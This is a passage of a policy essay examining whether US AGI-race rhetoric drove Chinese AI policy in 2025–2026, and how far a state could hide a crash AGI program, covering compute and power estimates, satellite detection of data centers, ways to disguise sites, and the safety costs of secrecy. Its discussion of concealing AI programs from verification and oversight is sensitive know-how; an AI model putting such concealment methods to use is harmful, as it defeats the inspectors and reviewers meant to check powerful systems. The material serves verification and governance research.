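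This declaration carried much more weight than the commission's because it came from the president, but it described a different reward for winning. According to Asia Times, the plan opens with the claim that the country whose AI products and services are most widely used will write the world's technical rules and grow richer and militarily stronger. This argument for market share doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, and it implies that a country that came second would lose money and influence without falling under the winner's control. The plan contained more than 90 policy actions, so it lacked the single goal of a crash program. It also encouraged American companies to publish open models, which Chinese companies could then download.

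China responded to the plan diplomatically three days after its publication, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The following month, his government issued guidance for "AI+", a program to bring AI into science, manufacturing, education, health care and other fields.

The Action Plan can't have supplied the idea for AI+, the first item in the sequence that looks like a match for an American policy. Li had introduced the slogan in March 2024, eight months before the commission reported, and its emphasis on using AI throughout the economy continued what Beijing had wanted for years. The August guidance looks like a match because it came a month after the Action Plan, which may have affected its timing or tone.

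Alibaba was a better candidate for conversion. Early in 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had described AGI as an enormous market. In September, at the company's annual cloud conference, he said that AGI was all but certain and would be only a beginning, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Self-improvement and ability far above the human level had both been missing from most Chinese discussion of AI.

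Wu didn't say that the first country to get there would dominate the others. He was also speaking to customers of a business that sells computing power and gains from persuading people that they will need much more of it. American executives had been saying similar things for at least a year. He more likely got the idea from competitors like OpenAI, whose products and spending he had to match, than from a policy document that was mostly about standards and regulation.

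### The commission moves on

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2025 Report to Congress* on November 18, 2025, almost exactly a year after it called for an AGI program. The program had been its top recommendation in the previous report, but it is missing from both the ten most important of the new report's 28 recommendations and the public list in the technology chapter. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, the two commissioners who had discussed the proposal with Axios in February, were still members, and the vote was again unanimous.

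The commission's first recommendation was now a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. It also proposed a "Quantum First" national goal for the United States to reach an advantage in quantum computing by 2030. The reasoning resembled the earlier case for AGI. The commissioners wrote that coming first "could yield irreversible strategic consequences", because a powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the world's data. They presumed that China was "actively racing" to build one and "likely concealing the location and status of its most advanced efforts".

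A presumption like this is hard to refute. If China announced a large quantum program, that would confirm it was racing, and if it announced nothing, that would fit the claim about concealment. The Air Force reasoned similarly in 1960 when searches for Soviet missiles kept failing.

The commission put the second of its ten key recommendations, on "advanced technology competition" with China, in a classified annex. Outsiders can't tell whether it was the AGI program or something else. A Chinese analyst who had taken the 2024 recommendation seriously would have had to decide whether the commission had lost interest or the program had become secret.

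On AI itself, the commission's public advice was about chips. It wanted the government to replace the presumption that some export licenses would be denied with a policy of denying them. It also wanted companies to rent China access to permitted advanced chips over the internet instead of selling them, so that the United States could cut off access later. These measures would slow China down without requiring the United States to build anything.

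### The Genesis Mission

Six days later Trump signed an executive order, the document that comes closest to what the commission had asked for in 2024. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) begins by placing the United States in a race for global dominance in AI and calls for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025) reports that officials also compared the mission's scale to the Apollo program.

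The mission is meant to use AI in science. The Department of Energy is to build a platform that joins its national laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of the research. The Department of Energy (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

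The order sets these deadlines, counted from November 24, 2025:

| Days | Task for the energy secretary |
|---|---|
| 60 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors |
| 90 | Identify the computing power available |
| 120 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | Review laboratories where AI could direct robots in experiments |
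| 270 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |

The order's last deadline fell on August 21, 2026. The dates are tight for a government program, but the order provides no money. It makes the work "subject to available appropriations", so the department would have to use existing funds or persuade Congress to provide more. For comparison, Brookings counted $650 billion in AI spending announced by four American companies for 2026.

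Genesis is therefore not an AGI crash program. It has high priority, but it has no very large budget of its own and at least 20 goals instead of one. The order never mentions AGI or superintelligence. A system that designed better batteries would count as a success for Genesis without bringing the commission's goal any closer. The mission might speed up AI research indirectly, since semiconductors are one of its priority fields, and the order refers to a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". But most of the work it requires doesn't depend on AGI being near.

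Even so, the order was the clearest test so far of the effect of the words alone, because a president had put the Manhattan Project and the AI race into a legal document. Some Chinese readers took it very seriously. Fudan University's *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (January 2026) finds "extraordinary strategic weight" in the order and describes an effort to reshape the whole American research system.

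### China's "answer" to Genesis

On December 23, 2025, 29 days after Trump signed the order, China launched an AI agent for its national supercomputing network. A scientist can describe a problem in ordinary language, and the agent divides it into tasks, assigns computing power, runs simulations and writes a report. CGTN's *China launches scientific-computing agent for supercomputing network* (2025) repeats an official newspaper's claim that the agent cuts a day's work to about an hour.

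The South China Morning Post presented this as a reply to Washington. The headline of the version in The Star, *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), describes China as taking on "Donald Trump's Genesis Mission". If that account were right, this would be a striking case of conversion, because the matching program came only a month after the declaration.

The article contains good reasons to doubt it. China had started the network in 2023 and officially opened the platform in April 2024. By the launch, it linked more than 30 computing centers, and the agent supported nearly 100 kinds of scientific work. Engineers could hardly have built all that in 29 days. Neither of the two Chinese officials quoted in the article mentioned Genesis. One talked about connecting scattered tools and data, and the other about changing how scientists organize research.

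The headline presents China's system as a response to the American one. But further down, the article notes that Beijing had called for AI to speed up scientific discovery in its AI+ guidance of August 2025, and calls the Genesis Mission "Washington's answer". Probably neither government was mainly answering the other, since both had large supercomputers and had noticed what AI could do for science. But an official in either capital could find support in the article for believing that the other side had moved first, which is how Merton thought the prophets of a war come to feel vindicated.

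Another Chinese launch that month, the Future Network Test Facility, is easy to confuse with this one. It is a system of high-speed optical cables that lets distant computing centers work together (Gizmodo, 2025). It spans 40 cities and about 55,000 kilometers, so its builders must have started long before Genesis.

The supercomputing network's later growth is harder to dismiss. In February 2026 its operators began testing a new site that used Chinese-made chips and was meant for jobs such as training trillion-parameter models, Feng reports in *China trials its largest locally made AI computing resource*. By April they had doubled the number of chips, according to Chik's *China doubles 'AI for science' computing scale in 2 months*. China Daily says the site, in the city of Zhengzhou, has 60,000 processors and calls it the country's largest facility dedicated to AI for science.

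Shortly before, China's industry ministry had been aiming for data centers with 1,024 AI chips, and analysts had cited the country's scattered, half-idle clusters as evidence that it wasn't racing. A state-backed cluster of 60,000 chips is a real change, and it came within five months of Genesis, in the same field. It is probably the best single piece of evidence that the order prompted Beijing to act.

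It still has a simpler explanation. The announcements stressed that the chips were Chinese, as one would expect from a country trying to escape American controls. The developer, Sugon, also gained a very large customer. The reported purpose was research on drugs, materials and energy, so if China was matching anything, it was an American science program. The number of processors may also overstate the cluster's power. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that even Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones.

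### Chips for sale

While Washington talked about dominance, it loosened its controls on the chips that dominance would require. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed that decision in July, the month of the Action Plan. On December 8, two weeks after signing the Genesis order and less than three weeks after the commission asked for stricter licensing, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue.

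The chip sales fit a race badly. A government that believed a few months' lead in AGI would decide the future of the world would not sell its only serious rival better chips for a share of the proceeds. It might do so if it instead saw AI as a large industry in which American companies should have the most customers. The sales should have lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States would race to AGI and use it against China (*s* in the earlier formula).

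China's reaction was just as odd for a country in a race. Brookings reports that Beijing limited imports of the H200 to favor its own chip industry. Chinese laboratories were short of computing power and would have trained better models sooner with more Nvidia chips. Beijing therefore accepted slower progress to become independent of foreign chips later. That makes sense if it expects the competition to last for decades and fears that Washington could cut off supplies again, but it would be a serious mistake if it expected takeoff within a few years.

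Chinese laboratories still trained their best models mainly on advanced Nvidia hardware in other countries, according to Graylin and colleagues, so the import limits may have hurt them less than it seems. A defender of the race story could point to this, but a state in a hurry would want both the imports and the hardware abroad.

### The Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the Chinese government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets its priorities until 2030. One passage encourages work on several kinds of AI and adds an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* gives this translation and treats the passage as a commitment to AGI, but also notes that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

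Analysts had already disputed the translation of this term, and commenters on the post raised the same doubt. A commenter replied that a five-year plan matters more than earlier documents on AI because it usually affects the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. If so, officials who had ignored AGI now had some reason to fund it.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan uses the mild verb "explore" for AGI, though elsewhere it calls for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who contributed to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), notes that the government's 2026 work report, published at the same time, didn't mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing regards AGI as a worthwhile pursuit for researchers over several years and doesn't want companies to stake everything on it.

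AI as a whole was far more prominent than before, with 52 mentions in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Martin Chorzempa, an economist, notes that the new plan uses military metaphors and refers to seizing the initiative in "fierce international competition", a tone he finds strikingly similar to that of the American Action Plan.

The similarity does not establish that Beijing was responding to Washington. The two Chinese plans were five years apart, during which ChatGPT appeared, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and DeepSeek became famous. Any of these could have increased the mentions of AI. The party had also agreed on the outline of the new plan in October 2025, a month before Genesis, although officials could have added details like the passage on AGI later.

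The plan's practical measures look like a response to the chip controls. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a national effort to send computing jobs to data centers with spare capacity, stop local governments from building wasteful new ones, and move organizations onto large shared cloud services. A Chinese state-backed think tank estimates that about 28% of organizations in China use the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Schaefer thinks Beijing is getting more out of its existing hardware because it can do little to speed up the engineering of better chips.

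ChinaTalk had said a year earlier that radical centralization of resources would signal a turn toward racing. The plan does centralize the management of computing power, and it raises the possibility of very large clusters. But it also aims to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized companies, whereas a crash program would take computing power away from them. Charles Sun, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, adds that the state used subsidies and government purchasing to make its preferences profitable, rather than telling companies which models to build.

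### Xi's speech and the laboratories, summer 2026

By mid-2026, Chinese AI companies were speaking more boldly about AGI than their government was. Semafor reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Zhipu, whose latest model had narrowed the gap with the best American ones, planned to use money from a stock listing to pursue AGI.

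Both companies had wanted AGI before 2025, but they now had more money to pursue it and more reason to think they could succeed. Chinese laboratories tended to mean something modest by the term. People at WAIC described it to Graylin and colleagues as AI "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several.

Xi opened that conference in July with his first keynote in its nine-year history. He emphasized open AI, benefits for developing countries and the need to keep AI under control. An AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". China and 28 other countries had just founded the cooperation organization that Li Qiang had proposed the year before. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

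Kristy Loke, who contributed to Graylin and colleagues' collection, reads the speech as Xi's clearest answer yet about what China wants from AI. In her view, by centering his strategy on openness, Xi implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. The speech is more believable because it fits what Chinese companies had been doing with their models. But Xi would have had good reason to give the same speech even if he had privately changed his mind.

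However, Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had already met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including some not yet released. If adopted, such controls would be better evidence that China is racing than anything in the Five-Year Plan.

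The reported limits were not yet policy. Heads of laboratories told Graylin at WAIC that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. He suggests that they may not have known about the discussions, that officials may have disagreed, or that the limits being considered may have been narrower than reported. Beijing also had motives unrelated to any American declaration. China's models had become valuable enough to protect, and after Anthropic released its Mythos model, Americans were also debating how to control access to powerful systems. Years of American chip controls had shown how a country can use its technology as leverage.

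### Which cause fits best

| American step | What it funded or required | What China did next | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | An intended $500 billion from companies and investors | Xi met entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder | DeepSeek's R1 |
| Wright's "new Manhattan Project", February 2025 | A one-day event | Nothing that looks like a response | – |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Over 90 policy actions | Proposal for an international organization, AI+ guidance, Wu's speech on superintelligence | AI+ dated from 2024, and Wu had American competitors |
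| Commission's second report, November 2025 | Nothing, because it was advice | Nothing that looks like a response | – |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Deadlines, but no new money | Science agent, Zhengzhou cluster, AGI phrase in the Five-Year Plan | A network begun in 2023, and chip controls |
| Permission to sell the H200, December 2025 | Sales of better chips to China | Limits on importing them | Support for Chinese chipmakers |
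| New American models, first half of 2026 | Nothing from the government | Larger AGI efforts at DeepSeek and Zhipu, reported plans to limit model exports | Chinese companies' own success and new money |

Chip controls explain the most. They account for the Chinese processors in Zhengzhou, the effort to use computing power efficiently and the limits on the H200. They are also what Chinese contacts complained about. When Graylin and colleagues ranked what people at WAIC wanted from the United States, the most frequent request was to remove companies from American blacklists. Access to advanced chip manufacturing and an end to cutthroat competition were also on the list, but a softer tone about the AI race was not. If American speeches had badly frightened Beijing, someone would probably have asked for fewer of them. (People from companies may of course care more about blacklists than Xi does.)

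DeepSeek's success best explains the leadership's interest in AI founders in early 2025, and it gave Beijing a reason to treat open models as a national strength. Visible American progress best explains Wu's speech and the laboratories' growing ambitions. The laboratories follow their competitors' products closely and would have done so even if American officials had said nothing.

American rhetoric alone therefore explains little of what Beijing did. It may have helped the Zhengzhou cluster get approval or helped get AGI into the Five-Year Plan, much as Reagan's speech helped Soviet weapons builders argue for projects they already wanted. No public evidence shows a Chinese official citing an American declaration as the reason for either.

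But the causes are not fully separate. Talk of a race helped win support in Washington for the chip controls, which then pushed China to build its own chips and clusters. Americans who warned of a race may therefore have helped bring one closer, even if nobody in Beijing listened to them.

These 20 months count against the simple version of the critics' claim, in which loud American talk is enough to set off a Chinese crash program. They are a much weaker test of the version that worried Todd's contacts in China, which concerned a high-profile American government project aimed at dominance. Washington never started one. An advisory commission and the president called for a race, but Congress didn't spend money on AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and China could buy better American chips at the end of 2025 than at the beginning.

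It is also too early to be sure that the talk had no effect. The Soviet leadership approved its packages of missile defense projects 28 months after Reagan announced his own program. By August 2026, only 21 months had passed since the commission's first report and nine since the Genesis order.

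## Whether a crash program could be kept secret

A government that starts a crash program to build AGI might want to hide that the program exists, how big it is, what it has achieved, and what its leaders believe about takeoff. It can lose one of these secrets and keep the others. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted only the research to be secret, because Congress would have to approve the funding. A government can also hide something from one audience but not from another, as the United States did during the Second World War.

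### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. The Army paid them out of vaguely labeled parts of its budget. By early 1944 the bills were too large for that, so the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff confided in three leaders of the House of Representatives, who got the money approved without telling other members what it was for. Harry Truman ran a Senate committee on waste in war spending, but he dropped his questions about the project when the secretary of war asked him to. He got a full account of the project only after he became president in April 1945.

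The press was harder to control. Wartime censors asked outlets including 11,000 weekly papers and every radio station in the country to avoid mentioning atomic energy, uranium or several other elements. By September 1944 the project's staff had a list of 77 violations, according to the website Flying Cars and Food Pills. Any editor who read the request could also have guessed that atomic energy had a military use.

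The project was least successful at keeping its secret from the Soviet Union, partly because physicists' silence aroused suspicion. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and American physicists did not respond. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes another Soviet physicist, Igor Golovin, as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. In 1942 Flerov, by then an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin recommending a Soviet bomb. Scientific Russia, a science news site, reports that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed his suspicion. The Nuclear Museum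 notes that he also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who went on to lead the Soviet program.

Leo Szilárd spent much of 1939 and 1940 persuading American physicists to stop publishing on fission, and they began withholding papers before Roosevelt approved a crash program. The policy worked against Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept back a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and German physicists, misled by their own measurement, turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. Scientists were still asking in 1946 to publish research they had withheld during the war (APS News, 2024). Withholding papers protected the results in them, but it also revealed that the Americans thought nuclear weapons were worth hiding.

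Soviet spies found out most of the rest. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact weeks before the first test. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* credits a later mission, which questioned the physicist Niels Bohr in November 1945, with supplying the missing information. This seems to overstate the mission's role, since the US government had published its own account of the project's science that August. Stalin and his foreign minister knew about the program but valued the weapon less than the Americans did. The same article reports that they saw relatively little use for atomic bombs in a full-scale war.

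| Secret | Most of Congress | Most of the workers | Soviet government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program existed | Didn't know | Knew of a secret plant, not of a bomb | Knew by 1943 |
| Its size | Didn't know | Saw only their own site | Knew in part |
| Its results | Didn't know | Didn't know | Had the bomb's design by mid-1945 |
| Its leaders thought a bomb was possible | Didn't know | Didn't know | Flerov guessed in 1942 |

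### The size of a training run

An AGI program would need a great deal of computing power in addition to scientists. Suppose a government sets aside 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. It uses 40% of that capacity and trains one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts (MW).

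These inputs are fairly accurate. The chip is roughly equivalent to Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for comparing AI computing power. Figures in *Huawei Horinger* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, imply that an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. In the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, it runs about half as fast, at about 10^15.

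*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. That figure is based on a server's specifications and excludes the building's cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds 20% to 40% for cooling and other overhead at peak load, so the builders would need 156 to 182 MW of capacity. But AI data centers typically use only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so 140 MW is a reasonable figure for a site in operation.

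The example is somewhat smaller than a frontier training run from 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that would have taken 145 days. Epoch also found the computing power used for frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 used around 4 × 10^27 operations, more than ten times as many as the example.

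A 100,000-chip site was the largest in the world in September 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first at 1,037 MW. Its newer count puts xAI's Colossus 2 ahead at 1,246 MW, with the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. Colossus 2 could complete the training run in the example in about a week.

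A program that stayed at 100,000 chips would be easier to hide than one on the scale of Colossus 2, but it would have little chance of reaching AGI first unless its researchers had found a much more efficient method.

### Finding the building

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. AI data centers pack so much power into each room that they need large cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Building them also takes many workers, with around 3,000 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. For these reasons, Epoch AI calls the comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt".

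In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data center, measured in H100 equivalents, would have to be for inspectors to miss it.

| Computing power | Electricity | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or a supermarket |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since everything fits in a 12-meter container |

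In one cited test, software that searched satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The example here is 140 MW, so outsiders would probably find it if nobody tried to disguise it.

Deliberate concealment makes the answer less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They start from Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, ten times the 100,000 in the example. The 10 MW limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

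A state could disguise a large site in several ways. It could put the chips in an old steelworks or smelter, where heavy, constant electricity use would look normal. It could also generate its own power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for the example. Building underground would hide the structure, and outsiders who noticed the excavation might not be able to tell it from other underground construction. All of these sites would still give off heat, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends infrared images, followed by inspections of suspicious sites.

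Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a similar site in China. It has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and a capacity of 170 MW before cooling. Epoch's analysts followed it from October 2023, when the land was being cleared. They judged that its first building was running in June 2025, partly because satellite images showed colored streaks that spinning cooling fans produce. Later they looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for parked cars, and used a local government notice to date the completion of another building.

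The results are approximate. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimate of Horinger's computing power from 89,000 H100s to 81,000. Epoch says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the real capacity is probably between 120 and 240 MW. That is accurate enough to tell a large program from a small one. But Huawei and the local officials weren't hiding Horinger, and a disguised site would be harder to measure.

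Horinger also suggests that a program using Chinese chips would be easier to find because it would use more electricity. Its servers need about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, compared with 1.3 for the H100 itself, or about 60% more for the same computing power.

These traces will shrink over time. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, in about six years the training run in the example would need less than 10 MW. If AGI turned out to require no more computing power than that run, satellites would no longer be much help in finding a program to build it.

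### Hiding inside ordinary data centers

A government could run a crash program in existing data centers instead of building new ones. A satellite photograph shows how big a data center is but not who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that deals to rent computing power are sometimes secret, so even a perfect analysis of a site may not identify its users. Epoch AI also finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, which leaves plenty of capacity where a program could be hidden. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

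In the United States, this would be very hard to hide from the government. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that a few companies own most of the chips and that cloud companies know who rents large amounts from them. But a secret government program would have those companies as partners. The example's 100,000 chips would be about 6% of the computing power Epoch estimates OpenAI has, and a classified contract could probably cover that much without attracting attention.

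A crash program would use much more computing power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that consolidating American computing power under one organization would alone bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. The government could consolidate it without new buildings, but paying customers would lose access, and publicly traded companies would have to explain to investors where their capacity had gone.

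China has less room to hide a secret program in its data centers but more control over who talks about it. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China, so setting aside 100,000 would take about 9% of them, and laboratories already short of computing power would notice. Chinese laboratories also train many of their best models on Nvidia hardware abroad, but Beijing could not rely on those chips for a secret program because foreign data-center owners may know who is renting them. However, Chinese companies would be much less likely than American ones to complain in public, and buying Huawei chips creates no American export-license record.

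Beijing would also have to keep local governments quiet, since they like to advertise their data centers. If officials who had announced every earlier data center suddenly stopped, an analyst might infer from the silence, as Flerov did, that a secret program was under way.

Either country could weaken the physical evidence by splitting a training run among many small sites, but more people would then have to know about the work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, watching and questioning people could therefore still expose a very scattered network.

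### People and what they know

Investigators can look for a secret program through its people and finances instead of its computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organizations most likely to do the research. The agencies could then check financial records for unusual hiring and chip rentals, interview researchers and those close to them, and offer whistleblowers a secure way to report. The paper also suggests fake recruitment to catch researchers willing to join a secret program.

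A secret is much more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose each person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. If 5,000 people know that the program exists, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them reveals it within a year. If only 50 people know its latest results, the chance is 1%. In practice the risk to the results would be higher, because spies would concentrate on those 50 people. Klaus Fuchs, who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union, was one of a small number of scientists who understood the whole bomb.

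A sudden drop in publication would be a clearer sign of a secret program in China than in the United States. American AI companies already keep much of their best research private for commercial reasons, so further secrecy would be weak evidence. Leading Chinese laboratories have published their models for anyone to download. If several of them stopped at once and their best-known researchers disappeared from conferences, foreign analysts would want to know why. They could still misjudge the reason, since a Chinese company might close its models simply to make more money.

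Spies can also steal from computers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes how attackers stole intellectual property in an attack on a leading American technology company's data center. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas one who got the Manhattan Project's bomb design still had to produce the plutonium.

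Released products are the most public evidence of what a laboratory can do. A government program wouldn't need to sell any, but *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that training a more powerful model requires learning from how customers use the current one. If so, developers could not keep their latest work entirely secret.

If AI takes over most of the research, however, fewer people will need to know about the results. That could make them easier to hide during an intelligence explosion, when a rival would most want to know about the results.

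### China's hidden lithography program

A recent Chinese program shows how well a government can keep such secrets. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed a secret effort to copy the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML had mastered the technology, and it had never sold such a machine to a customer in China.

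Former ASML engineers finished building a prototype chipmaking machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It could produce the light needed but had not yet made working chips. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei helped coordinate a wider effort by thousands of engineers and kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Staff on its chip teams often slept at work, and some had limited access to their phones. Intermediary companies sometimes concealed who was buying the parts.

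The Chinese government never hid its belief that advanced chips mattered, since self-sufficiency in them was a public goal. It hid the laboratory's existence better, though not perfectly. Huawei's recruiters had been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020. A team under ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents in 18 months, and a Chinese institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. The result stayed secret for most of a year. In April 2025, with the prototype already built, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. (He may still be right about a machine for mass production. In mid-2026, Reuters described the Chinese system as years away from that.)

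This makes a secret Chinese AGI program more plausible. China can evidently put thousands of engineers to work on parts of a secret program and keep its main result from the public for months. Finding no sign of an AGI program is therefore less reassuring, especially if the program wouldn't need a huge data center. A program that did need one would be harder to hide than the prototype, which fits on a single factory floor.

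Reuters learned of the laboratory because people talked, and outsiders can't count any programs that have stayed secret. Foreign intelligence services may also have known about this laboratory long before the public did.

According to state media, Ding Xuexiang runs the strategy that includes the lithography program. He is the vice premier who said China would not engage in unrestrained international competition, so his words are a poor guide to what Beijing is building. But the program is weak evidence of a race to AGI, because American chip controls gave China good reason to want lithography machines anyway.

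### What secrecy costs in safety

A secret program also has fewer people to check whether its AI is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project) that this could be disastrous. He guesses that AI companies already keep new capabilities to themselves for three to nine months, and he expects them to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to build more powerful systems.

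Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to work out whether the latest AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares them to the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and decided it was safe. He expects an AGI project to face equally serious disputes, with fewer calculations and more speculation.

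He wants developers to disclose what their best systems can do and publish a safety case, a detailed argument that they aren't endangering anyone. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models while keeping the weights secure. He thinks this would multiply the brainpower examining the safety case by 10 to 1,000. He admits that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks officials tend to exaggerate this harm, because a government like China's would probably find out through spying anyway.

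Kokotajlo once thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. This is the weakest part of his argument if China was still indifferent, because proof that AGI works could give Beijing a reason to start. His point about spies doesn't depend on whether China is racing. If Beijing already knows the results through spies, hiding them from American scientists makes the project less safe without keeping much from China.

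A defender of secrecy could reply that a closed program can have its own critics. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks, and a board of technical experts that could refuse to approve training a new model. Staff could dissent through a representative who kept them anonymous. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

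These measures would help, but the program would have to give up some secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its legal authority, so Congress would have to know that the program exists. The board would also need the results, because it has to know what a model can do to judge it. A program could inform Congress and a few hundred outside experts with security clearances while still protecting its methods and weights. That is far fewer reviewers than Kokotajlo wants, but far more than a few dozen insiders.

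### How long each secret could last

The times below are rough guesses at how long a crash program started in the next few years could stay secret from the public. A capable foreign intelligence service would probably find out sooner.

| Secret | American program | Chinese program | Likeliest giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Months, or a year or two if small | One to several years | Budgets, hiring and leaks |
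| Size, at a new site | Until builders install the cooling | The same, or longer if disguised | Satellite images |
| Size, in existing data centers | A year or more if small | A year or more if small | Missing chips |
| Results | Months | Months to a year or more | Spies, departing staff and products |
| Takeoff beliefs | Until the leaders spend heavily | The same | The amount of money |

The United States would have trouble hiding the existence of a program, because Congress must fund it and there is no world war to provide cover. A peacetime president could start a small program with existing classified funds, but not one costing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. China has no comparable legislature or free press, and its lithography program suggests it could keep an AGI program secret for years.

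Outsiders would probably learn a new site's size before it was running, since Epoch was able to follow Horinger's construction for 20 months before the first building went into operation. But they might take the site for an ordinary commercial data center and not realize that a crash program existed.

Whether a program could keep its results secret depends on how fast takeoff is. If takeoff lasts ten years, a program that hides each advance for nine months gains little. If it lasts three months, the program could reach superintelligence before the public heard that it had built AGI, but only if the program's security was much better than that of the Manhattan Project or today's AI companies.

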